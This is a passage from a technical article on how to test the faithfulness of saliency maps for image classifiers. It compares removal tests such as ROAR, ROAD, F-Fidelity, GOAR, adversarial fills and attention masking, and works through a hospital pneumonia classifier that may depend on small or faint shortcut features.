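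ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered data sets and trained five networks for each combination of collection, method and share of pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with eight methods, five shares and three repeats, a total of 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet because it would have needed too many.

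### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining creates a new problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. The hospital's version could be a classifier that tells which lung has pneumonia. A perfect map marks the diseased lung, so ROAR greys out the left lung on some films and the right lung on others. The new network only has to find the grey patch, so its accuracy stays at 100% even though all the diseased tissue is gone, and ROAR would give the map the worst possible score.

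Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask (the shape of the removed area) and x′ the altered film, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information the altered film gives about the class, which limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask gives on its own. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered film.

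In the two-lung example, the classes are equally common, so knowing the class is worth one bit. The first term is 0 because the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known. The second is 1 because the mask determines the class. The third is 0 because the grey patch is visible on the altered film, so knowing the mask as well would add nothing. The total is one bit, which is enough to classify every film correctly. If the fill matched its surroundings so well that nobody could find the patch, the third term would be 1 and the total 0.

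The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white masks of CIFAR-10 images. With masks from integrated gradients averaged as in SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another network could tell almost without error which pixels the experimenters had replaced with the average colour. A map that traces the object's outline is likely to leak the most, so ROAR may give good maps worse scores.

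### Filling the holes less visibly

Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes harder to find. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together, which gives a smooth transition across the hole. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the fill by its smoothness.

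The two removal orders agreed much better with the new fill. When the average colour was the fill, the ranking of eight saliency methods from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the least important first. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference with the new fill. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

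In tests that removed the most important pixels first and retrained the networks, changing the fill from the average colour to interpolation also moved the SmoothGrad-style version of integrated gradients from worst to best of the four versions compared. Leakage may therefore partly explain Hooker and colleagues' poor result for SmoothGrad, although they used different photographs and larger networks.

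Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that either is right, and interpolation has its own bias. If a map marks isolated pixels of the tag, interpolating from their neighbours restores them almost exactly and the lettering stays legible, whereas marking the whole tag makes the lettering disappear. A speckled map would then score worse than a smooth one even if both identified the tag equally well.

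Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that smooth maps tend to score better under both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred maps or spread their local maxima, without using the image or the model, and compared the results in 81 combinations of data set, map and share of removed pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 combinations and the ROAD result in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that its maps matched Grad-CAM under ROAR after smoothing.

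Song and colleagues argue that blurring can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't show that the map is more informative. They are right, but their argument doesn't show that the score is wrong. Averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate without adding information, so a blurred map could rank the pixels more accurately than the speckled original.

Their comparison of two random masks is more convincing, since neither depends on a model. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate after they removed half the pixels individually at random, but 28% accurate after they removed a random rectangle of the same area. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 62% for individual pixels and 5% for a rectangle. A test that compares a compact map with a speckled one therefore mostly compares their shapes, unless the experimenter gives each map a random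 baseline of the same shape.

### What a retrained model shows

Even with a perfect fill, ROAR has another problem because it measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, while the map explains the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

That reply is weakest when the data contain more than one good feature. Zhou and colleagues replaced labels at random in their bird experiments because a model that already has good features can fail to use a new one, even if the new one predicts the label perfectly. This also misleads a retraining test. Suppose the tag and the state of the lung each predict the label perfectly, and the hospital's classifier uses only the tag. A faithful map marks only the tag, but it fails the test because a model retrained without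 the tags uses the lung instead and is just as accurate. A map that wrongly marked both would pass, because removing both would leave the retrained model with nothing to use.

Hooker and colleagues expected this kind of redundancy and removed pixels in several steps, so that accuracy would eventually drop when the last redundant feature was gone. A late drop can show that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

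A map can also pass ROAR without any connection to the model. Song and colleagues construct images of two pixels. A coin toss sets each pixel to 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. Their initial map marks either pixel with equal probability, depending on which one the model and the method treat as important. Removing the marked pixel leaves an attainable accuracy of 75%. They then replace the map with a rule that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the model. The attainable accuracy falls to 50%, which is the best possible ROAR result.

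Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with artificial data that show the same difference. Only four of the 16 inputs carry information about the label, and they define the worst possible ranking as one that puts the other twelve first. When they removed those twelve inputs without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they consider an error of the test. When they retrained, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative inputs.

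But all 16 inputs also share a common source of noise. A linear model can improve its predictions by using the uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the informative ones. Overwriting the uninformative inputs breaks this subtraction and makes the predictions worse. The original model did depend on those inputs, so part of the drop in performance without retraining correctly reflected that dependence. The retrained model needed only the four informative inputs because it could combine them to cancel the noise they shared.

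ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks. If the hospital plans to cover all tags and train a new classifier, ROAR shows how well that classifier would do. It doesn't show whether the current classifier depends on the tag.

### Practising on random holes

A compromise is to train on images with random holes, so that the network gets used to missing pixels without learning to associate the shape of the holes with a class. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method of this kind, Eval-X, which trains a substitute model on images where each pixel is masked with a probability of 50%. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the existing model (trains it a little further) once, then uses the result to test every saliency method.

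F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on images with at most a fraction β of their pixels removed at random. During the test, it removes a random part of the marked pixels, up to the same limit. A 224 by 224 film has about 50,000 pixels, so with β = 0.1 the limit is about 5,000. If a map marks 20,000 pixels and the tester wants to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes 5,000 instead of 10,000. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy, and a large fall is good. A second score measures the fall when unmarked pixels are removed in the same way, and a small fall is good.

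The masks at test time can still reveal the class because they depend on the map. But the model was fine-tuned only on masks unrelated to the class, so fine-tuning did not reward using the mask to predict the class. This reduces the leak without having to disguise the removed pixels.

Even with a cap on the number of removed pixels, the holes can be arranged differently from those used in fine-tuning. Removing 5,000 pixels at random from the whole film takes out about one in ten everywhere, while removing 5,000 from a marked area of 10,000 takes out half the pixels in that area and none elsewhere. Fine-tuning with random patches as well as single pixels, which Zheng and colleagues allow for, would probably help.

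The F-Fidelity paper validates its test by degrading an existing explanation method step by step with random changes, so the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. It reports that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. It also reports that the ordinary test without fine-tuning sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that agreed with the known answer. If the random changes made the maps more speckled, though, a test that merely preferred smooth maps could have recovered the ranking too.

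The fine-tuned model is closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it is still a different model. The hospital could check how often it and the original give the same prediction on unaltered films. Even if they always agreed, fine-tuning might have made the model rely somewhat less on the tag and more on the lung, since training with random holes rewards a model for not depending on any single area.

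### Shifting the image instead of erasing pixels

Park and colleagues object to removing whole pixels. Suppose that films of two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map gives these pixels credits of 1, 2 and 0, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. The first map describes the difference correctly, but a retrained network can separate the classes as long as either of the first two pixels is intact. Accuracy drops only when both are gone, which takes two steps for either map, so ROAR scores the two maps the same.

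The same reasoning matters more for a faint feature that covers the whole film, such as the scanner's noise pattern. If a few intact pixels are enough to detect the pattern, ROAR has to erase nearly the whole film before accuracy drops. That would erase the lungs too, so the result would provide little information about either.

GOAR therefore subtracts the map from the image, a bit more at each step, so subtracting a map of the noise pattern would weaken that pattern without changing the rest of the film. Simple subtraction leaves traces that a retrained network could use to guess the class, just as it can use the shape of a hole. To remove these traces, GOAR adds a little noise to the altered image and cleans it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. It then retrains the classifier and counts every image that has been misclassified at any step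 so far. The count is cumulative because subtracting too much can make a misclassified image's class recognisable again.

Park and colleagues report that, on artificial data, GOAR distinguished good maps from bad ones where pixel removal failed. They also tried it on small tables of data and on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. To use GOAR on radiographs, the hospital would need a diffusion model trained on them and a new classifier for each map and step. It would still learn about the retrained classifiers rather than its own.

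The cleaning step uses a diffusion model, which is built to remove noise, so it might also erase the scanner's faint pattern from every film, whatever the map marked. Accuracy would then drop for all maps, and a map that marked the lungs would wrongly appear to have located the pattern. The hospital could test for this by running the cleaning step on films without subtracting anything first.

### Adversarial values as a fill

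Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, remove a marked pixel by replacing its value with the one from an adversarial copy of the image. They make this copy by changing all pixels slightly, in ten steps, in the direction that increases the model's error. They choose the maximum change so that a model that sees only complete adversarial copies performs at about chance level. The replaced patch has no obvious outline. The method doesn't use interpolation, and it tests the original model without retraining it.

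Researchers compared filling in removed pixels with adversarial values, zeros and an extended version of ROAD's interpolation, and ran the same comparison on sound recordings and brain signals. One check uses a random map. Removing the pixels it ranks highest first should affect accuracy in the same way as removing the lowest first, so the area between the two accuracy curves should be zero. For images, the average area was 0.000 with adversarial values, 0.022 with interpolation and −0.001 with zeros.

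This check is much too easy to pass. The first and last thousand pixels of a random ranking are both random samples, so the two curves should coincide on average for any fill, including one that makes every image unrecognisable. Zeros passed even though they do considerable damage. When Hsieh and colleagues removed pixels at random, the average loss over all steps, as a share of the loss at complete removal, was 76% for zeros, 53% for adversarial values and 54% for interpolation. The best saliency method reached only 84% with zeros, so most of the effect did not depend on the map.

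A second check tests whether the two removal orders rank the saliency methods the same way. Adversarial values gave the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings, but in only five of the nine image settings. On ImageNet, interpolation gave higher agreement for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial values. Replacing pixels with zeros gave negative correlations on ImageNet.

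Another problem is that an adversarial fill adds evidence for something else rather than taking evidence away. Ilyas and colleagues' training sets show that adversarial changes can contain features a network uses to recognise another class. If the hospital filled the lungs with adversarial values, the prediction might change even if the classifier had been relying on the tag, because the attack can create false evidence wherever the classifier responds to it. An attack can also miss an input that matters. The toy network from the first section outputs 1 for any input above 1, so a small attack on an input of 2 changes nothing, although removing the input would lower the output to 0. AIM therefore seems better suited to testing where a model is easy to mislead than to finding what it based its decision on.

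### Removing patches by attention masking

A vision transformer can process an image with part of it removed and no pixels put in its place. It cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of the tokens. Attention masking sets the weights of the removed patches to zero, so their contents cannot affect the result.

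Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three ordinary fills on breast MRI scans. Their data set had 1,022 scans, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and kept all of a patient's scans in the same group. The transformer classified 57% of the test scans correctly. They then ran deletion tests on seven saliency methods, only some of which were class-specific (they explain the score of one class).

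The "black" fill was ten standard deviations below the average brightness and the "white" fill ten above it, both outside the range of the test scans. The third fill was each scan's own lowest brightness. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking and three class-specific methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients across all layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

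| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's lowest brightness | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176, and the intervals were far apart. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that strong out-of-distribution artefacts made the methods look alike under fixed fills.

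The values in the table, which are averaged over the three classes, support this. If the model gave the same output for every altered scan, its average confidence in the correct class would be exactly one third, because its three probabilities add up to 1. The values in the black column are between 0.346 and 0.358, so the model probably stopped distinguishing between scans after the first few black patches, whichever patches those were.

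Most of the improvement didn't require attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues call the most principled strategy. Filling the removed pixels with the lowest brightness in the scan was enough to put the best method 0.153 ahead of random. The choice of fill also changed the ranking of the methods less than the paper's emphasis on this point suggests. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second, or tied, in all four columns, and the differences between them were well within the confidence intervals.

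The results call for caution, partly because the study covers only one task and one network. For GMAR, another of the seven methods, the paper gives an area of 0.412 with attention masking in one place and about 0.446 in another, without explaining the difference. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, so that the maps no longer explained a particular class, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the area for the random ranking. The low accuracy is a smaller concern, because a map can be faithful to a poor model. But if a model's confidence is often low, it has less room to fall.

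Attention masking removes the artefacts that come from unnatural pixels, and it doesn't need a new model that could learn from the shape of the holes. But the main objection still applies. Suppose a token normally takes 50% of its weighted average from the tag's patch and 30% and 20% from two others. Masking the tag's patch raises the other weights to 60% and 40% to keep the total at 100%. The output therefore changes both because the tag is missing and because the other two patches count twice as much. Near the end of a deletion curve, a handful of patches receive all the attention weight, which never happens with a complete scan. Poolpol and colleagues do not report training their model with missing patches, so these inputs were out of distribution inside the network even though no pixel looked unnatural.

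One possible remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on texts with masked words until such texts count as normal input, and confirms this with a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs. The model's performance did not decrease on any of 16 data sets. This fine-tuning was still considered necessary even though RoBERTa had learned to fill in masked words during its original training. A breast MRI model never trained on images with missing patches would presumably need it more.

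Fine-tuning would normally reintroduce a difference between the tested model and the one in use. The hospital can avoid this by fine-tuning its classifier with randomly masked patches before putting it into service, then testing that same classifier. It would have to recheck diagnostic accuracy, because the result for text may not hold for radiographs. It also could not use this approach to learn what its old classifier had been doing.

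## Removal tests when the feature covers a few pixels

Removal tests should work well on small features if they remove only the feature, but researchers seldom do this. They usually remove hundreds or thousands of pixels at a time, so the feature disappears along with a lot of other content. A spot of 6 by 6 pixels covers only 36 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 0.07%. Filling such a small hole from its surroundings barely changes the film, so the replacement value matters much less than it does for a large hole. If the pneumonia score still drops, the spot probably mattered.

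### Steps larger than the feature

Poolpol and colleagues recorded their model's confidence after every 5% of a breast scan. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tested maps for a model that describes images in words, and reported results only at 5%, 15% and 30%. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, replaced 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a blurred copy, using 500 photographs of birds and dogs. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, used the finest steps, with 128 levels between 0 and 90%. The table shows the size of these steps in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

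| Source | Smallest step | Pixels | Multiple of the 36-pixel spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poolpol and colleagues | 5% | 2,509 | 70 |
| Gong and colleagues | 5% | 2,509 | 70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.8% | 903 | 25 |
| Trędowicz and colleagues | about 0.7% | 353 | 10 |

Suppose the pneumonia score depends only on the spot. One map marks exactly the spot's 36 pixels, and a second marks a square of 30 by 30 pixels that contains the spot. With a step of 903 pixels, the first step removes the whole spot under either map. The score falls by the same amount and doesn't change after that, so the two maps get identical deletion scores, although the second marks 25 times as many pixels. With steps of 5%, a map marking a square of 50 by 50 pixels that contains the spot would also get the same score as the exact map.

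The coarse map can even do better on this test than the precise one. After removing the 36 marked pixels, the tester must remove 867 more to complete the first step, and the precise map assigns zero to all the pixels that are left. Software breaks such ties by some fixed rule. If it goes row by row from the top, it removes almost four rows along the upper edge of the film. With the coarse map, the tester instead removes the tissue around the spot, and if the model uses that tissue even slightly, its score will fall further.

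Trędowicz and colleagues remove pixels in steps of only 353, but their main test starts with the least relevant pixels and stops at 90%, so the 5,018 highest-ranked pixels are never removed. If the model uses only the spot, every map that ranks the spot in that top tenth gets a perfect result. The small steps don't help distinguish a precise map from a coarse one, because the two differ in how they rank the pixels that are never removed.

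### Averaging over the whole curve

The obvious remedy is to remove one pixel at a time. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) define the area under the curve with one removal level for each pixel. Computing this area exactly would take 50,176 runs of the model for a single film, so they estimate it from a random sample of levels and prove limits on the likely error.

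A good estimate of the area can still fail to distinguish a precise map of the spot from a coarse one. In the worst case, the coarse map ranks the spot last within its square of 900 pixels. The two maps' curves then differ only while between 36 and 899 pixels are missing, which is 864 levels, or 1.7% of the total. A random sample of ten levels misses this stretch 84% of the time. Even the exact areas hardly differ. If removing the spot lowers the probability of pneumonia from 90% to 40%, they differ by 0.017 × 0.5, or about 0.009.

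Deletion area varies between images by much more than the 0.009 gap between the two maps. For one of their networks, Trędowicz and colleagues report an average deletion area of 0.257 ± 0.169. If the second number is a standard deviation, as it is in their other tables, it is about twenty times that gap. Comparing both maps on the same images would cancel part of this variation, but few readers would see such a small difference in a table of results as important.

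The problem also affects methods designed to do well on the test. Møller and colleagues train a network to draw maps with the best possible area, using a randomly chosen level at each training step. Fewer than 2% of those levels lie below 900 pixels, so training does very little to teach the network to place a small spot precisely.

A better option is to stop early by lowering L, the number of removal steps in AOPC. Let D be the fall in the score when the spot disappears. With single-pixel steps over the whole film, the precise map gets an AOPC of 0.999 D and the coarse one gets 0.982 D. With L = 100, the precise map gets 0.64 D and the coarse one zero.

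*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) does something similar for classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples called prototypes. It computes the area only for the first 2% of the image. It also looks for the smallest removed area that causes a large drop, which roughly indicates the size of the region the model responds to. But on a 224 by 224 film, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, 28 times the size of the spot. The cut-off has to fit the smallest feature the hospital cares about. Stopping at 30%, as Poolpol and colleagues do in an additional analysis, hardly helps with a feature this small.

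### Patches that don't fit the feature

Many methods score patches instead of pixels, so the smallest area a tester can remove is one patch. If a vision transformer divides a film into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, removing one patch takes away 256 pixels, at least 220 of which lie outside the spot. A randomly placed spot also crosses a patch border about half the time. Removing one patch then leaves part of the spot behind, and the model may still detect it.

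Results in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) show the effect of patch size. The researchers used LIME and D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, to explain an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds. The images showed people working next to a robotic arm. LIME used 100 segments, each covering 1% of the image on average, while D-RISE built its maps from finer random masks. The researchers counted how many pixels they had to remove, in the order given by each map, before the detector stopped finding the object. For people, they had to remove 4.3% of the image with LIME's maps and 5.7% with D-RISE's. For the robot's much smaller gripper, the figures were 1.4% with LIME's maps and 0.6% with D-RISE's.

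Patches can also be too small. Andres and colleagues tried a third method that slides a covering square, 32 or 64 pixels wide, across the image. It produced good maps for the gripper but none at all for the people, presumably because no single square hid enough of a person to affect the detection. The hospital can't know the right size for an unknown feature, so it would have to try several.

### Films that don't have the spot

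If one film in ten has the spot, averaging over all films reduces its effect to a tenth. On the other nine, the map marks something else, and the test measures how important that is. The hospital should look at groups of films separately. It can group them by ward and machine, which it knows for each film, even though it doesn't know which films have an unknown spot. It could also group films by the position of the marked region, as long as it forms the groups on one set of films and runs the test on another.

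Some tests also leave out the most interesting films, which are the ones the model got wrong. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, include only correctly classified images. If the spot makes the classifier call a healthy patient's film "pneumonia", this rule would exclude the film. The rule is sensible for comparing saliency methods on ordinary photographs, but a hospital looking for shortcuts should keep the errors and analyse them separately.

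### A test built for small features

A more suitable test removes one small region and compares the result with the removal of other regions like it:

1. Choose a size in advance, such as 6 by 6 pixels, and find the square of that size with the highest total score on the map.
2. Fill the square from its surroundings and record the fall in the probability of pneumonia.
3. Do the same on the same film with 99 random squares of the same size, from places at a similar distance from the edge.
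4. Subtract the average fall for the random squares from the fall for the marked one.
5. Average this difference over many films, then repeat everything with larger squares.

The random squares show how much the probability falls when any comparable patch disappears. They have to match the marked region in shape as well as size, as Song and colleagues' random masks suggested. In a test by Trędowicz and colleagues, integrated gradients did better or worse than the control depending on the control's shape. The researchers kept only 10% of the pixels in each image and filled in the rest by interpolation. For one network, the average probability of the correct class was 28.3% when the pixels were chosen by integrated gradients, 51.6% when they were scattered at random, and 13.5% when they formed a single box in the centre. The scattered pixels have an unfair advantage, because interpolation can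 rebuild most of an image from an even sample.

Position matters because the middle of a film usually contains more that the model uses than the corners do. If the map marks a corner and the random squares come mostly from the lungs, the corner will look unimportant even if it has some effect. Filling the same corner on films from other wards is another useful control. If that also lowers the probability, the fill is probably responsible.

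The number of films needed is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²,

where δ is the true average difference between the marked square and its controls, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from film to film. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose removing the spot lowers the probability by 5 percentage points more than removing a control does, so δ = 0.05. The value of σ depends on the classifier, and the hospital should estimate it from a small trial. As a rough stand-in, take the 0.169 that Trędowicz and colleagues found for deletion areas. Then

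n = (2.8 × 0.169/0.05)² ≈ 90.

Detecting an effect of 2 points would require about 560 films, and detecting an effect of 1 point would require about 2,240. With 90 films and 101 runs per film, the test requires about 9,000 runs of the model, less than a fifth of the number required for a pixel-by-pixel curve on one film.

If only a tenth of the films had the spot and the hospital averaged over all of them, δ would drop to 0.005 and the same formula would give almost 9,000 films. About 900 of those would have the spot, ten times as many as before. This assumes that the results vary as much on films without the spot as on films with it. If removing a small square from films without the spot barely changes the results, the hospital would not need many more films with the spot than before.

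Testing several regions or sizes also requires more films, because each test has its own 5% false-alarm rate. With ten tests, the simplest correction lowers the rate to 0.5% for each, which raises the number of films needed from 90 to about 150. Trędowicz and colleagues use a slightly more efficient correction when they compare their method with nine others.

A clear positive result would show that the classifier depends more on the marked square than on similar squares nearby. Radiologists would still have to work out what is in the square, but examining 36 pixels is much easier than searching a whole film. A coarse map could pass the test with a 30-by-30-pixel square and fail with a 6-by-6 one, a difference the usual deletion score would not show.

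### Measures that reward compact maps

Instead of changing the removal test, Zhang and colleagues add a separate measure that favours small marked areas. Their Compact Activation Score is

ξ = C × P_T/P_A.

C is the share of the model's overall activation for the class that falls within the fine-grained map. P_T is the number of cells in the full grid, and P_A is the number of cells where the fine-grained map is nonzero. A high score is good.

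On a 7 by 7 grid, a map that covers seven cells and contains all the activation gets a score of 1 × 49/7 = 7. A map that covers one cell and contains a fifth of the activation gets 0.2 × 49/1 = 9.8. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a map that leaves out four fifths of the activation. It is also easy to manipulate. Adding a tiny value to every empty cell of the second map would lower its score from 9.8 to about 0.2, though nobody could see the difference on the screen.

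The calculation uses activations from inside the network and removes nothing. It therefore has some connection to the model, but a cell can be highly active without affecting the output much. The results show that compactness and removal can rank methods differently. On dog photographs with a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues' own method scored 10.45 and had a deletion area of 12.08 (multiplied by 100). A rival method, SCOUT, scored much lower, at 6.19, but had a better deletion area of 11.24.

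On bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues' method had the highest score and the lowest deletion area. They credit part of its performance to a step that separates neighbouring locations. Without that step, the score fell from 9.53 to 8.31 and the deletion area was 10.14. But the paper reports two deletion areas for the full method, 10.27 in its main comparison and 9.27 in its test of the step. The step improved both measures if 9.27 is correct, but if 10.27 is correct, it made the maps more compact and very slightly worse at locating what the model needs.

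Tests with a fixed pixel budget have the opposite bias. Trędowicz and colleagues search for the smallest region that preserves the model's output, and a longer search produces a more compact mask. When they kept the top 10% of pixels on 100 images, the probability of the correct class was 79.6% after 50 steps of the search and 73.1% after 500. They explain that a compact mask ranks fewer pixels, so much of the 10% comes from pixels with nearly equal scores. The hospital could avoid both biases by reporting the size of the smallest square that passed the test and how much more its removal lowered the probability than the control removals did.

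### Two copies of the same evidence

Suppose the ward prints its tag at both the top and the bottom of the film, and either tag is enough for the classifier. The output is then f = max(a, b), where a and b are 1 if the top and bottom tags are present and 0 if they are removed. Removing either tag alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The test with matched squares would find no effect for either tag, however many films the hospital used. A null result therefore shows that the output doesn't depend on the feature while everything else is in place, not that the model ignores the feature.

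Andres and colleagues measured this effect on images of a table where a robot assembles battery kits, with several identical batteries in view. They removed pixels in the order given by the D-RISE map of one battery. The ordinary deletion score, which tracks the detector's highest confidence in any battery, was 0.62. When they kept the same maps and removal order but counted only boxes that overlapped the chosen battery, the score fell to 0.03. The detector lost the chosen battery after they had removed 2.8% of the pixels, but they had to remove 35.8% to change the result for batteries as a class. With only seven images, the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

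Their solution works because an object detector gives a separate box for each battery. The hospital's classifier outputs one score for the whole film, so the two tags can't be followed separately. The choice of map can hide the problem further. Trędowicz and colleagues found that their masks usually marked only one or a few of the strawberries or monitors in a photograph, as extremal perturbation did with duplicated patches. They consider this the correct answer to their question because the marked objects were enough to preserve the prediction.

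The copies don't have to look alike. If a patient has obvious pneumonia and the film also has a tag, either the lung or the tag may be enough for a confident diagnosis. Removing the tag then changes nothing, and the radiologists might conclude that the classifier doesn't use tags. But the same tag could produce a false diagnosis on a healthy patient's film.

One way to find such a feature is to test whether it is sufficient. If f = max(a, b), keeping only one tag gives an output of 1, so either tag passes. But keeping only a 36-pixel spot means filling in the other 50,140 pixels, which produces an image unlike anything the model has seen. It is safer to paste the spot onto ordinary films that don't have it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag. Pasting only works if the hospital already has a candidate to paste, and it would miss a feature that works only with another. If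 f = min(a, b), adding just one of the two has no effect, while removing either when both are present lowers the output to 0.

### Removing groups, and averaging over them

The hospital could also remove several regions together. A film of 224 by 224 pixels holds 1,369 separate squares of 6 by 6. There are 936,396 ways to choose two of them and about 427 million ways to choose three, so nobody can try them all on every film. The hospital also can't find the pair step by step, by removing the square with the largest effect and then looking for the next, because removing either tag alone has no effect. It needs a reason to group certain regions, such as that they look alike or that the map marks them both.

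With duplicates, there may also be no single best ranking. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the best area is also the best at every level if each best set of n pixels is contained in the best set of n + 1. Now add a weaker sign c to the two tags, so that f = max(a, b) + ½c and all three inputs equal 1. The most damaging single removal is c, which lowers the output by ½. The most damaging pair is a and b, which lowers it by 1. That pair doesn't include c, so no ranking can be best at both levels. The order c, a, b gives outputs of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, while a, b, c gives 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Both have an area of 2.75, so the deletion score doesn't distinguish a map that puts the weak sign first from one that puts it last.

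Shapley values deal with duplicates better. In max(a, b), whichever tag joins first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½ on average. The hospital can estimate the value for one named region without computing values for all the other pixels. It can draw random orders and, for each one, run the model on only the earlier pixels, with and without the region. In the two-tag example, 100 orders (200 runs) would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05.

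This averaging gives each copy less credit as the number of copies grows. Each of ten identical tags gets only 0.1, and such small effects take more runs to detect. In a random order, half the film is also missing on average when the region joins, so the method avoids the problem of duplicates but brings back the problem of unnatural images, unless the hospital has trained its classifier with missing patches.

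A method described as approximating Shapley values can also miss a feature that appears twice. Zhang and colleagues describe their credits as approximate Shapley values, but they compute each one by weakening one location in the network's last feature maps and subtracting the new output from the original. A Shapley value averages many comparisons, and theirs is only the one in which everything else is present. For two tags far apart, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 for each. Their procedure also weakens the nearest cells by about 46%, so it could partly detect two copies right next to each other.

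### Faint features and features without a location

Deleting pixels removes everything those pixels contain, which is a serious problem when the feature is faint. In the earlier linear model, the faint pattern added 5.9 to the score in total, but only about 0.00004 per input. Blacking out a 6 by 6 pixel square, which has 108 inputs, lowers the pattern's contribution by 0.004. It also removes the visible picture in that square. With inputs of medium brightness and random signs, the picture's contribution is typically about 0.05 in either direction, twelve times as much as the pattern's.

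Larger holes increase the pattern's share of the change relative to the picture's, because the pattern's contributions all add up while the picture's partly cancel. But the tester would have to black out about 11% of the film before the pattern's share matched the picture's typical share. With a real network, the damage from a hole that large would make the result hard to interpret.

Matched controls don't solve this because they contain as much of the pattern as the marked square does, so the pattern's effect cancels out when the hospital subtracts one result from the other. The test would correctly show that no region stands out, but the radiologists might conclude that the model has no hidden shortcut, even though the pattern matters more than anything they can see. Controls from films without the pattern would avoid the cancellation, but those films would also differ in other ways, and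 each square would still account for only a tiny share of the effect.

A classifier may rely on a feature that is spread across the whole film, such as the slight blur of the portable machine. Almost every rib and vessel shows that blur, so the score may hardly change until most of the picture is removed. The removal can also add misleading evidence. A black square has sharp edges that the blurred film lacked, and a model that responds to sharpness may react to them. Filling the square smoothly avoids the edges but creates an area with no detail, which could look like even stronger blur. To test the blur itself, the hospital would have to change the sharpness of the whole film and leave the anatomy in place.

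## Removing a named property from the whole image

The easiest way to change a film's sharpness while keeping its anatomy is to blur a sharp film. The hospital can take films from its fixed machine, blur each one about as much as the portable machine would, and run the classifier on both versions, without having to draw a map or decide which pixels to remove. If the average predicted probability of pneumonia rises from 20% to 35%, the classifier responds to blur.

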